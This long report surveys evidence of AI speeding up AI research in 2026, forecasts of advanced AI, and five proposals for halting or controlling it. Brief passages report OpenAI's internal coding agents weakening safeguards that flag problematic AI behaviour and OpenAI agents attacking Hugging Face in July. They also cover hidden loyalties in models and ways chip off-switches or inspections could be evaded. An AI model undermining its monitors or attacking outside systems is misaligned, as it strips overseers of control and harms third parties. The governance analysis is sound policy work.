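OpenAI estimates that the share of research tasks its agents finished without help doubled between March and October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, it rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The agents succeeded 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

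OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they delegate to the agents. The figures would exaggerate the improvement if researchers had learned to pick tasks that suit the agents, and understate it if they had become more ambitious. When OpenAI asked researchers what they would give up to keep the agents, the median answer was 30% of the team's compute or 40% of its staff. The agents are clearly valuable, but these figures do not measure how much faster OpenAI's models are improving.

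METR tried to measure how much AI progress had sped up at Anthropic, where its staff worked for eleven weeks with access to internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results. Using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score, METR concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4 times, so the doubling may not apply to the whole industry.

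Outsiders cannot check much of this reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because publishing it could help other developers move faster. That reason is plausible, but it means that competition between developers kept evidence of a common danger from the people who might have to respond to it.

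A doubling in the overall pace of AI progress implies a much larger change in researchers' work, because models improve through more training compute as well as better methods. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, estimates that methods would have to improve two to three times as fast as before to double the overall pace on their own.

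Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. In Cotra's simple model the two matter equally, so the rate of discovery is proportional to √(labour × compute). With the same compute, doubling the rate takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Easy discoveries also run out sooner, so she puts the present figure at around ten. Anthropic's staff had informally reported about twelve.

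If ten times the labour only doubles the pace of progress, a shortage of compute is already holding research back considerably. That would make a halt easier to organise, because a company that runs more copies of an AI researcher still needs chips for their experiments, and a few cloud companies own most of those chips.

It is less clear whether the acceleration will reinforce itself. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) describes a loop in which a better model does more research work, this adds to the total research effort, and the greater effort produces a better model. He asks whether this loop can keep speeding up progress without more compute.

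The speed of AI progress depends on whether each improvement leads to a larger or a smaller one. If a one-point improvement led to a further improvement of 1.2 points, for example, the next would be 1.44 points, and the improvements would keep growing. If it led to only 0.8 points, the next would be 0.64, and all the improvements together would never total more than five points.

Davidson thinks METR's findings make the first stage of the loop look much stronger than he had believed, because a moderate improvement in models produced a large increase in useful research work. At the second stage, extra labour has roughly doubled the pace of progress without being blocked by a lack of compute, which rules out the most pessimistic views of how much compute limits research. But compute could become a tighter limit later, and some methods may work only on larger training runs. He revised his view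 of the third stage only slightly.

He concludes that the evidence could still go either way. Even without a self-sustaining acceleration, he expects full automation of AI research to make progress two to three times as fast, a pace he doesn't think people can handle. In the example above, that would reduce two years of warning to between eight and twelve months. The treaty conference would fail in either case, but the five companies would still have time to act. If an explosion reduced the warning to days, only the regulator would have time to act.

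### What forecasters expect

On 10 November, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, updated its forecasts to expect advanced AI much sooner. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all think that, unless developers deliberately slow down, 2027 will probably be the year when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on a team of the best human researchers without any AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. In August, the member who expected the fastest progress gave only a 50% chance of reaching the first milestone before 2029.

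They used several methods. Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgement, with no further acceleration, gives July or September 2027. Extending the productivity gains that staff report gives mid-2028. Their own model gives February 2027 if they keep only the simulations that match the speed-up they infer from METR's report. The methods rely on overlapping evidence, and METR's report was the largest single influence on the new forecast, so the results do not independently confirm one another. In August, even the version of their model with the fastest forecasts had given less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November. They could not reach a firm conclusion about why it was wrong.

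In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months, and that he wants a pause until the methods for controlling it are much better.

A panel of experts surveyed in April and May expected much slower progress. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) asked whether most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed, and if so, when. The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their tasks, for at most five times the cost of human labour. The median expert put the chance of such agreement before 2100 at 80% and, assuming it happened, expected it in 2050. The median date among superforecasters, who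 have excellent records of predicting world events, was 2047.

Part of the gap between 2027 and 2050 arises because the two groups answered different questions. A company could automate its own research years before AI became a cheap replacement for every lawyer and accountant, and the panel would then have to agree that this had happened. The automation of research matters more for the speed of takeoff. But AI that is better than top experts at virtually all tasks is close to the panel's definition of AGI, so the two groups also disagree about how fast AI will improve.

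The panel also answered before the summer's acceleration and METR's report. Its experts expected the best model at the end of 2026 to have an 80% chance of completing software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. By 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR had already measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would not solve a mathematical problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

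Forecasters who expect rapid progress have been wrong too. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) first estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their scenario *AI 2027*, and later revised this to about 75%. An error of that size would delay a takeoff by months or a few years. The recent record is therefore a reason to give forecasts of rapid progress more weight than the panel's, though forecasters who were right about benchmarks may still be wrong about when AI can run a research programme on its own.

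### The case that AI is a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the idea of a sudden takeoff that transforms the world. They distinguish between inventing a method, building useful products with it and getting people to adopt them. Adoption is slow because organisations have to change how they work. Electric motors, for example, did little for factory productivity for decades, until owners redesigned their buildings and production lines around them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are most dangerous, which would give society time to adapt.

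Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to make society more resilient by having many defenders at different points. A model that writes a persuasive email cannot detect whether the sender is advertising a product or running a fraud, but an email provider can look for signs of fraud in the messages it handles. Restricting AI to a few companies concentrates power. It also creates single points of failure, because a flaw in one widely used model affects every product built on it. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that drastic measures meant to control superintelligence would do great damage if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology. For example, a powerful emergency authority created for a takeoff that never came could remain available to ambitious leaders for decades.

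Economic evidence mostly supports their view of adoption. According to Todd, AI has not yet had large effects on employment or GDP, and people were using it for 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025. But most forecasters had predicted only 4%. The combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic reached $100 billion in July 2026, more than superforecasters had expected by the end of the year.

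Events in 2026 also support their argument about single points of failure. In June, one government order led Anthropic to withdraw two models from all its customers. In July, Hugging Face detected the attack on its own systems and used an open-weight model to investigate after commercial models refused to help.

The July attack is harder to reconcile with the belief that slow adoption gives people time to prepare. OpenAI's agents ran mainly on a research model that no customer had used, so the danger came before any adoption outside the company. AI developers can also use a new model in their own research as soon as they have trained it. The rest of the economy could take decades to adopt AI and still get little warning of a danger that began inside one company.

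It also looks doubtful that people at AI companies will be as cautious in dangerous settings as Narayanan and Kapoor expect. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI disclosed in October that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. The company had therefore given agents enough access to interfere with its safety monitoring.

Their argument applies better to some ways of seizing power than to others. A ruler who wants to replace soldiers with robots has to buy the robots, test them and get the armed forces to use them. That could take years, even if the AI that runs them appears overnight, so opponents would have time to notice. A plotter who uses exclusive access to AI for hacking or strategic advice needs no such preparations. So even if AI spreads slowly through the economy, people may need to be ready for some of its dangers within weeks.

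### Agreeing on rules before a crisis

If the people who control AI agree in advance what evidence will trigger a halt and who will carry it out, they don't have to negotiate while the danger grows. Suppose the five companies in the first example had done this, and needed only one day to confirm that the evidence met their rule. Their response time would fall from 52 days to 11, which is still too slow for a one-week warning. If they had also rehearsed the shutdown and could finish it in two days instead of seven, they would need only six days, nearly as fast as the regulator, without giving one body the power to decide for them.

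American stock exchanges have a rule of this kind. If the S&P 500 share index falls 7% from the previous day's close before 3:25 p.m., trading stops for 15 minutes. This happened four times in March 2020, and nobody had to meet to decide on it while prices were falling. The rule is easy to apply because everyone can see the index and agrees on its value.

No comparable number exists for AI. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for what it calls dramatic acceleration. As Cotra describes it, the company reaches the threshold when overall progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic said in its filing to sell shares that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has.

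METR's central estimate was that Anthropic's benchmark scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Under a hypothetical rule that halted work when the rate doubled, using the central estimate or the bottom of the interval would allow work to continue, while using the top would trigger an immediate halt. The companies would have to agree on which figure to use before they knew the result, or they would spend the warning time arguing about statistics. A legal speed limit on recursive self-improvement, or the standby cap proposed in California, would face the same problem.

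Measurement can also come too late. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR found it plausible that Anthropic's models of 15 July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, though it agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. By the time the review was published, sixteen weeks had passed, which is longer than a three-month warning. The problem may get worse, because the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

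A rule written too early may require the wrong things. Amodei says that when a company commits to a fixed list of safety requirements for future models, requirements that turn out to matter very little can easily take up 95% of the compliance work. Legislation is much harder to change than a company's own policy. He therefore favoured measures that would inform governments and let them react quickly later, such as requiring companies to disclose their safety tests and report serious incidents.

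The parties can reduce this problem by agreeing on the procedure in advance and leaving the technical tests open to revision. They can decide who receives the evidence, how long that person has to decide, what happens if the result is unclear, and how work restarts. This makes it harder for an official to invent an emergency or spare a friend, but anyone who controls the measurements can still control the outcome.

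Preparation saves time only if people finish it before the warning. With the invented negotiating times in the first example, five companies that began talking in early December 2026 would have a rule by mid-January 2027. A treaty conference that began on the same day would finish in June 2028. If Lifland and colleagues are right, AI will probably have been doing the work of the best human researchers for at least five months by then.

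## Arrangements that separate the power to stop AI from the power to use it

Five proposals would arrange control over advanced AI so that the power to halt it does not bring sole use of it, much as either keyholder can keep a two-lock safe-deposit box shut but both are needed to open it. One would divide permission to run AI chips among international bodies, and another would let a single project train AI models but leave their use to competing companies. Two would have governments share control, one to build superintelligent AI and the other to prevent it. The fifth needs no agreement, because it relies on each major power's ability to wreck a rival's project.

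### Weekly permission to run AI chips

*d/acc* (2025), an essay by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, discusses technologies that help people defend themselves without giving more power to central authorities. Buterin's first choice for controlling AI is to make people legally liable for the harm it does. If he became convinced that liability was too weak, he would want a way to impose a "soft pause", which would cut the world's available compute by 90–99% for one or two years at a critical moment.

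Manufacturers would add a small trusted chip to industrial AI hardware but not to consumer devices. The hardware would keep running only if three major international bodies, at least one with no military ties, all signed a permission each week. The signatures would be the same for every device, so the bodies could not switch off one company's machines and leave another's running. The chips could also require proof that the signatures had appeared on a blockchain, a public record very hard to alter. Without that proof, the three bodies could announce a pause and secretly pass their signatures to a favoured developer.

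Because permission requires all three bodies to sign, any one of them can cause a halt by refusing. One captured body could stop most of the world's AI, or demand payment for not doing so. But it could not keep using AI that everyone else had lost, so an aspiring dictator would gain much less from capturing it than from capturing an AI project. Accidental shutdowns may be a more common problem. If each body had a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing to sign in any given week, the chance of an unintended shutdown within a year would be about 14%. Requiring only two of the three signatures would lower this to less than 0.02%, but a halt would then take two refusals.

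After a refusal, the chips would run until their last signature expired, which could take a week. That is fast enough for a pause but too slow to contain an incident like the one in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents took only three days to attack Hugging Face. The pause would also slow research without ending it. In Cotra's simple model, where discovery depends equally on labour and compute, a 90% cut in compute reduces the rate of discovery to about a third if labour stays the same. If AI systems do all the labour, the cut reduces labour by 90% too, and the rate falls to a tenth.

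A signature that covers every device cannot make exceptions for hospitals or for people defending networks against the system that caused the alarm. The signing bodies would probably hesitate to order a pause until the danger was extreme. Buterin sees the lack of exceptions as an advantage, because governments normally exempt their armed forces from safety rules and he thinks militaries are the most likely to cause a disaster with superintelligent AI. Until a crisis came, the mere ability to pause would do developers little harm. He accepts that the scheme is a stopgap, because in five years a laptop will probably be able to do what now needs a supercomputer. People would have to use the pause to strengthen their defences against hacking, engineered diseases and manipulation.

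No AI chip yet works this way. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) sets out a detailed circuit design for a related scheme. Each chip would contain thousands of small security circuits, each controlling a simple operation that the chip needs. A circuit generates a random number and sends it to whoever authorises the chip's use. The authoriser signs a licence for that number, and the circuit checks the signature before allowing a fixed amount of computation. When the allowance runs out, the circuit stops its part of the chip. The design relies on withholding permission because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that its owner has hidden and disconnected. Ten thousand such circuits would take up about 0.5% of an Nvidia H100. A thief would have to disable most of them without damaging the chip.

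Several parties could share control of the signing key, so that no thief or captured government could issue licences alone. But Petrie's licences apply to particular chips, as did those in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024), an earlier scheme that used firmware, the built-in software that runs a chip. This lets an authoriser cut off smugglers without disturbing anyone else, but also lets it cut off a political opponent. The scope of each signature therefore matters as much as the number of parties who must sign it. A universal signature, valid on every chip, would prevent such targeting. But unless the chips had trustworthy clocks, an owner could keep some in a warehouse for a year, collect the unused signatures and run the chips on them during a pause.

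In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rates 20 mechanisms by how close they are to practical use. Off-switches built into chips still need research and development. A rule requiring several parties to cryptographically approve a training run gets the lowest rating, "speculative". Nobody has built a prototype, chosen the signatories or decided what happens when one of them does not answer. Ansari cites an estimate that the more advanced chip controls would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that the new chips would take another four years to spread widely. If the work began in December 2026, the chips would not be widespread before mid-2032. Firmware could add an off-switch to chips much sooner, but a skilled attacker could defeat it more easily. Ansari also expects many states to reject any arrangement that lets others disable their chips remotely.

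### One project that builds models for others to use

Without new hardware, a halt is easier to organise if only one organisation trains the most capable models. Davidson, who on balance opposes merging the AI companies, has suggested merging only one stage of their work. A single Western project would do all the pre-training and check the resulting models for catastrophic risks. More than five companies would then adapt the models, build products and compete to sell them. The project could do only what its work required, and outsiders would monitor it closely. It would have no products of its own to favour and could not lobby politicians. As the companies' only supplier, it could still overcharge them, so a regulator would probably have to control its prices.

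Only this project could increase pre-training compute, so its managers could stop that growth in the West by themselves, or the government above them could order them to. No Western rival would profit by carrying on, but developers in other countries might, and Davidson acknowledges that international racing could still be a problem. If each company held a copy of the weights, a model already on sale would be harder to withdraw because every company would have to act. If the project ran all the models on its own machines, it could withdraw them within hours, but it could also cut off any company it disliked.

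A captured project would be far more dangerous than a captured company, which several competitors could expose and replace. If the project's staff hid a loyalty in the base model, every company's product might inherit it, and nobody would have an independently trained model of equal ability to help look for it. Davidson's own case for rival developers relies on their training models by separate methods, but in his design the companies compete only to sell products built on one project's model.

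The project would also have each new model to itself while testing it, and Davidson would let it turn its models into AI researchers for its own work. If testing took three months, the project's staff would have the best AI in the West three months before anyone else, and more careful testing would lengthen their advantage. Courts and outside evaluators could have access from the start of the tests, but somebody would still have to check that nobody inside the project was using the model to plan a seizure of power. Davidson proposes banning the project from all other activities and watching it closely, though he thinks the idea needs more work to establish whether it could limit the project's power.

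### A project that several governments share

Forethought's international project would assign monitoring to governments that have their own reasons to distrust the host. The nine founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and four countries essential to making chips: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would need the project's approval to train a model using more than 10²⁷ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps in training.

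Votes would be proportional to shares in the project. The United States would hold 52%, the other eight founders 15% between them, and countries in good standing 10%. Further members and investors could buy the remaining 23%. Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, including which company builds the AI, what limits to set on its values and when to deploy it, would need two-thirds. All nine founders together would have 67%, just enough. If the eight smaller founders had equal shares and one refused, the remaining founders would have about 65% and would need votes from non-founders.

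Forethought's summary adds that two-thirds of the founders must agree to a major decision, so any four could block it. The draft treaty text omits this condition, and without it the United States could end up able to make major decisions alone. Companies can buy shares but cannot vote. If they bought the whole 23%, and the treaty counted only voting shares, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5%, which is enough to pass a major decision.

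The list of major decisions doesn't mention a pause, so Washington could apparently order or refuse one by itself. But the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches in the project's data centres, half of which would be in the United States. If each leader could use the switches alone, any of the nine could stop the project almost at once, whatever the result of a vote. Forethought doubts that the United States would accept this. In a milder version, each founder would own some of the chips and could destroy only those. If the eight smaller founders owned half the chips in equal parts, one of them could remove only about 6% of the project's computing power, too little to stop the project.

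Each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model weights. Forethought suggests Shamir's secret sharing, a method that can split the encryption key. To let any *k* holders recover the key, the key's owner picks a random polynomial of degree *k*−1 whose value at zero is the key, and gives each holder the polynomial's value at a different point. If *k* is six, any six holders can reconstruct the polynomial and recover the key, but five who pool their values learn nothing about it. This protects a stored model from a thief or a disloyal member. But to run the model in the ordinary way, somebody has to decrypt it, and whoever controls the machines where that happens may be able to copy it.

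Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) explains the voting rules. If AI improves fast enough after the first AGI, the project that built it could become a de facto world government, because nobody else would be strong enough to resist it. In that case, it argues, voting shares should be fixed, since a country could otherwise gain votes by creating digital citizens or by using robots to raise enormous numbers of children. Shares should also be unequal, because one vote per country would give each person in about 100 small countries at least 100 times the voting power of an American. However, fixed shares could become very unfair as populations changed, and nobody yet knows how to design a good world government. The founders would therefore have to replace the whole arrangement within five years of achieving AGI or by 2045, whichever came first.

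A deadline may not be enough, because if the project became as powerful as Forethought thinks possible, whoever controlled it after five years would have little reason to hand it over and would be able to refuse. The plan's aims are also in tension, since no single country is supposed to control superintelligence, yet part of the argument for American membership is that the United States "still controls the vast majority of what happens".

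Forethought replies that the realistic alternatives could be worse, since the United States probably would not join with less influence and might build AGI alone. Members of a coalition fear being dominated by each other, so they should insist on checks that a single government would not impose on itself. This is a reasonable argument for preferring the plan to a purely American project, but a weaker one for preferring it to development by several well-regulated companies. The plan's author has also become more hesitant about it since he first wrote it. He now thinks it more likely that the acceleration after AGI will be fairly modest and that commercial incentives will lead companies to solve AI alignment.

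### A treaty under which large training runs stop by default

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* contains a draft treaty under which governments would cooperate to prevent superintelligence until they know how to make it safe. Its authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that believes superintelligence built with anything like current methods would likely cause human extinction.

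The treaty would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly less than the Chinese company DeepSeek used for a leading model in 2024. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both on site. Smaller runs would need no permission. People could keep using existing models but could not greatly improve them through further training. A technical body could allow exceptions for safe uses such as medical software and order a pause if an approved run produced worrying results.

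An executive council, at first just the United States and China, would supervise this body. The council would act only when both countries agreed, so neither could raise the limits alone, and a disagreement would leave the ban in place. Either country could also veto the body's decisions. In an emergency, the body's director-general could tighten the limits immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

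The same vetoes could also obstruct enforcement. The United States or China could apparently overrule an order to pause one of its own training runs. Both must also consent to a challenge inspection, in which inspectors visit a suspected secret site within 24 hours, so either could refuse an inspection on its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the model for these inspections, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's council vote against it. Copying that rule would be awkward with only two members, but the treaty could let either one demand an inspection of the other.

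If a country were caught cheating or left the treaty to build superintelligence, the others could impose sanctions, sabotage its computers or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. A country that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and surrender its large clusters of chips or make them unusable. Stronger options include switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's clusters.

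### How inspectors would check

Verification would start with the chips, which are expensive and come from only a few factories. Within 120 days, each country would have to move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into a declared and monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach the 10²⁴ limit, so a small hidden cluster would be of little use for banned training. The authors think that intelligence services can probably find data centres with 10,000 H100s, are unsure about 1,000, and expect serious difficulty below 100. For clusters of 16 to 100 chips, the treaty would depend heavily on sales records, police work and whistleblowers, who could receive asylum abroad.

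Inspectors would then have to find out what the declared chips were doing. Training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so slow cables can make large training runs impractical. Inspectors could also measure electricity use and repeat some of the declared work to see whether the results matched. Each government might suspect the other of tampering with the measuring equipment. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record the data entering and leaving a cluster without any processor that both sides have to trust. Later checks could use the record as evidence, though it would not prove compliance by itself.

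Ansari considers physical inspections possible now and thinks governments need equipment that reveals tampering rather than equipment that prevents it. Software that classifies computing work has identified AI training with 95% accuracy when the owners cooperated, but nobody has systematically tested it against people trying to evade it. Even 95% accuracy would leave inspectors with many false leads. If 10 of 1,000 workloads were secret training and the software misclassified 5% of each kind, it would flag nine or ten secret runs and about 50 innocent ones.

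*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests that governments could use checks on exported chips, such as comparing a buyer's declared use with its line of business, to test methods for later AI agreements. These checks detect violations but do not enforce the rules. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), an agreement also needs clear rules and an institution to settle disputes and penalise violations. Without these, governments might not agree on how to respond if an American inspector found a secret Chinese training run.

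Better algorithms would steadily undermine a treaty that counted only chips. MIRI's paper cites a historical trend of the compute needed for a given ability falling to a third each year. If 16 H100s were a safe limit today, the equivalent limit would be about five after one year and less than one after three. The proposed treaty would therefore ban research into more efficient training as well as the training itself. Officials would interview researchers and keep track of where they worked, which is far more intrusive than counting chips.

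The authors wrote in 2025 that running existing models did not seem to contribute much to creating superintelligence. AI agents have since taken over part of the research at leading companies, so inspectors today would need to know what a model was working on as well as whether anyone was training a new one. The authors had warned that a model's work would be harder to verify, and that verifying it might become impossible as AI improved.

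A treaty with these powers could itself support a dictatorship, since a government that tracks chips and researchers can use the information against its opponents. The MIRI researchers accept this risk but consider the present course worse, because a company that built a superintelligence it could control might put perhaps one to ten people in charge of the most powerful technology in history, with little to stop them from keeping it. Narrow powers and international oversight would reduce the danger from the treaty. Their argument is persuasive if superintelligence is near. If it is decades away or impossible, people would live under the surveillance without having avoided anything.

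### Sabotage as a veto

Governments may never agree to such a treaty, but they can already interfere with each other's AI projects. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that this could be enough to prevent any government from trying to dominate the world. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that seemed close to an overwhelming advantage, or to losing control of its AI, would have to expect its rivals to disable the project.

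The rivals would begin by spying on it. They could then sabotage it secretly, for instance by bribing an insider to corrupt the training data. If that failed, they could openly attack the power supply or cooling of its data centres, first by hacking and then with missiles. Finally, they could threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues believe that the major powers are already in this situation and need only recognise it. They doubt that a voluntary moratorium could work, because armed forces want many of the abilities it would forbid.

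MAIM allows any sufficiently capable rival to stop a project, so even a harmless project survives only if the most suspicious rival tolerates it. A mistaken attack could start a war. To make mistakes less likely, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to allow inspections, build large data centres far from cities and explain in advance how they would escalate. AI inspectors might eventually examine secret code and report only whether it broke the rules. States could also install joint off-switches, which would make violence unnecessary but need much the same hardware as Petrie's scheme.

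*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that the threat of sabotage maintains stability only while each side can see and reach the other's projects. If developers learned to protect their projects from hackers and spies, rivals could threaten them only with missiles, a situation that *Against racing to AGI* (2025) considers dangerously unstable. A government might then have to choose between accepting a rival's superintelligence and attacking a nuclear power.

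Hendrycks and colleagues answer that a project would be very hard to protect completely. An underground data centre could take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and rivals could sabotage it during construction. Insiders would remain a danger after it opened. States could also agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit their missile defences.

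This addresses large new buildings better than it addresses faster research on chips a company already owns. A rival might see nothing unusual from outside. Even OpenAI took about eight weeks to understand what its own agents were doing before and during the July attack. Foreign spies would have to understand a dangerous change faster than that, and in time to stop it. Destroying the original data centre would not remove copies of the finished weights stored elsewhere.

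MAIM also gives people little protection from their own government. A president who replaced disloyal officials with obedient AI might not threaten any foreign power, so no rival would have a reason to intervene. He could also attack a competitor's ordinary AI project on the pretext that it was a bid for world domination. Hendrycks and colleagues intend the standoff to be temporary, and hope that the fear of sabotage will push states to accept inspections they would otherwise refuse.

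### The five designs compared

| | Weekly signatures (Buterin) | One pre-training project (Davidson) | International project (Forethought) | Treaty against superintelligence (MIRI) | Threatened sabotage (Hendrycks and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who can start?** | Anyone with the chips, while all three bodies sign | Only the project can pre-train more capable models; companies can adapt them | The project, or a member with its approval above 10²⁷ FLOP | Nobody above 10²⁴ FLOP without an exception; from 10²² FLOP, anyone with American and Chinese approval | Any state whose rivals tolerate the project |
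| **Who can stop?** | Any one of the three bodies | The project's managers or the government above them | The United States by vote; possibly any founder by kill switch | The technical body; the United States or China by refusing approval | Any rival able to sabotage the project |
| **Who can block a stop?** | None of the bodies, though chips without the mechanism keep running | The managers, unless the government overrules them | The United States in a vote, but nobody if each founder can use the switches | The United States or China, by vetoing a pause order or an inspection | A state that hides or protects its project well enough |
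| **What could one captured party do?** | Shut down most industrial AI, or extort money by threatening to | The project could hide a loyalty in every company's products | The United States could control ordinary decisions; another founder might shut the project down | The United States or China could shield its own violations from inspectors | Attack a harmless project on a pretext |
| **How fast is a halt?** | Up to a week after a refusal | Hours to days for training; longer for models that companies hold | Almost at once by kill switch; longer by vote | At once for emergency limits; about a day to enter a suspected site | Hours to months, depending on how soon a rival notices |
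| **What technology is missing?** | Tamper-resistant chips that check shared signatures | Reliable tests for hidden loyalties and secret internal use | Kill switches that the host cannot disable, and a way to run shared weights without letting the host copy them | Reliable checks on what running models are doing | Dependable ways to see software progress from outside, and trusted AI inspectors |
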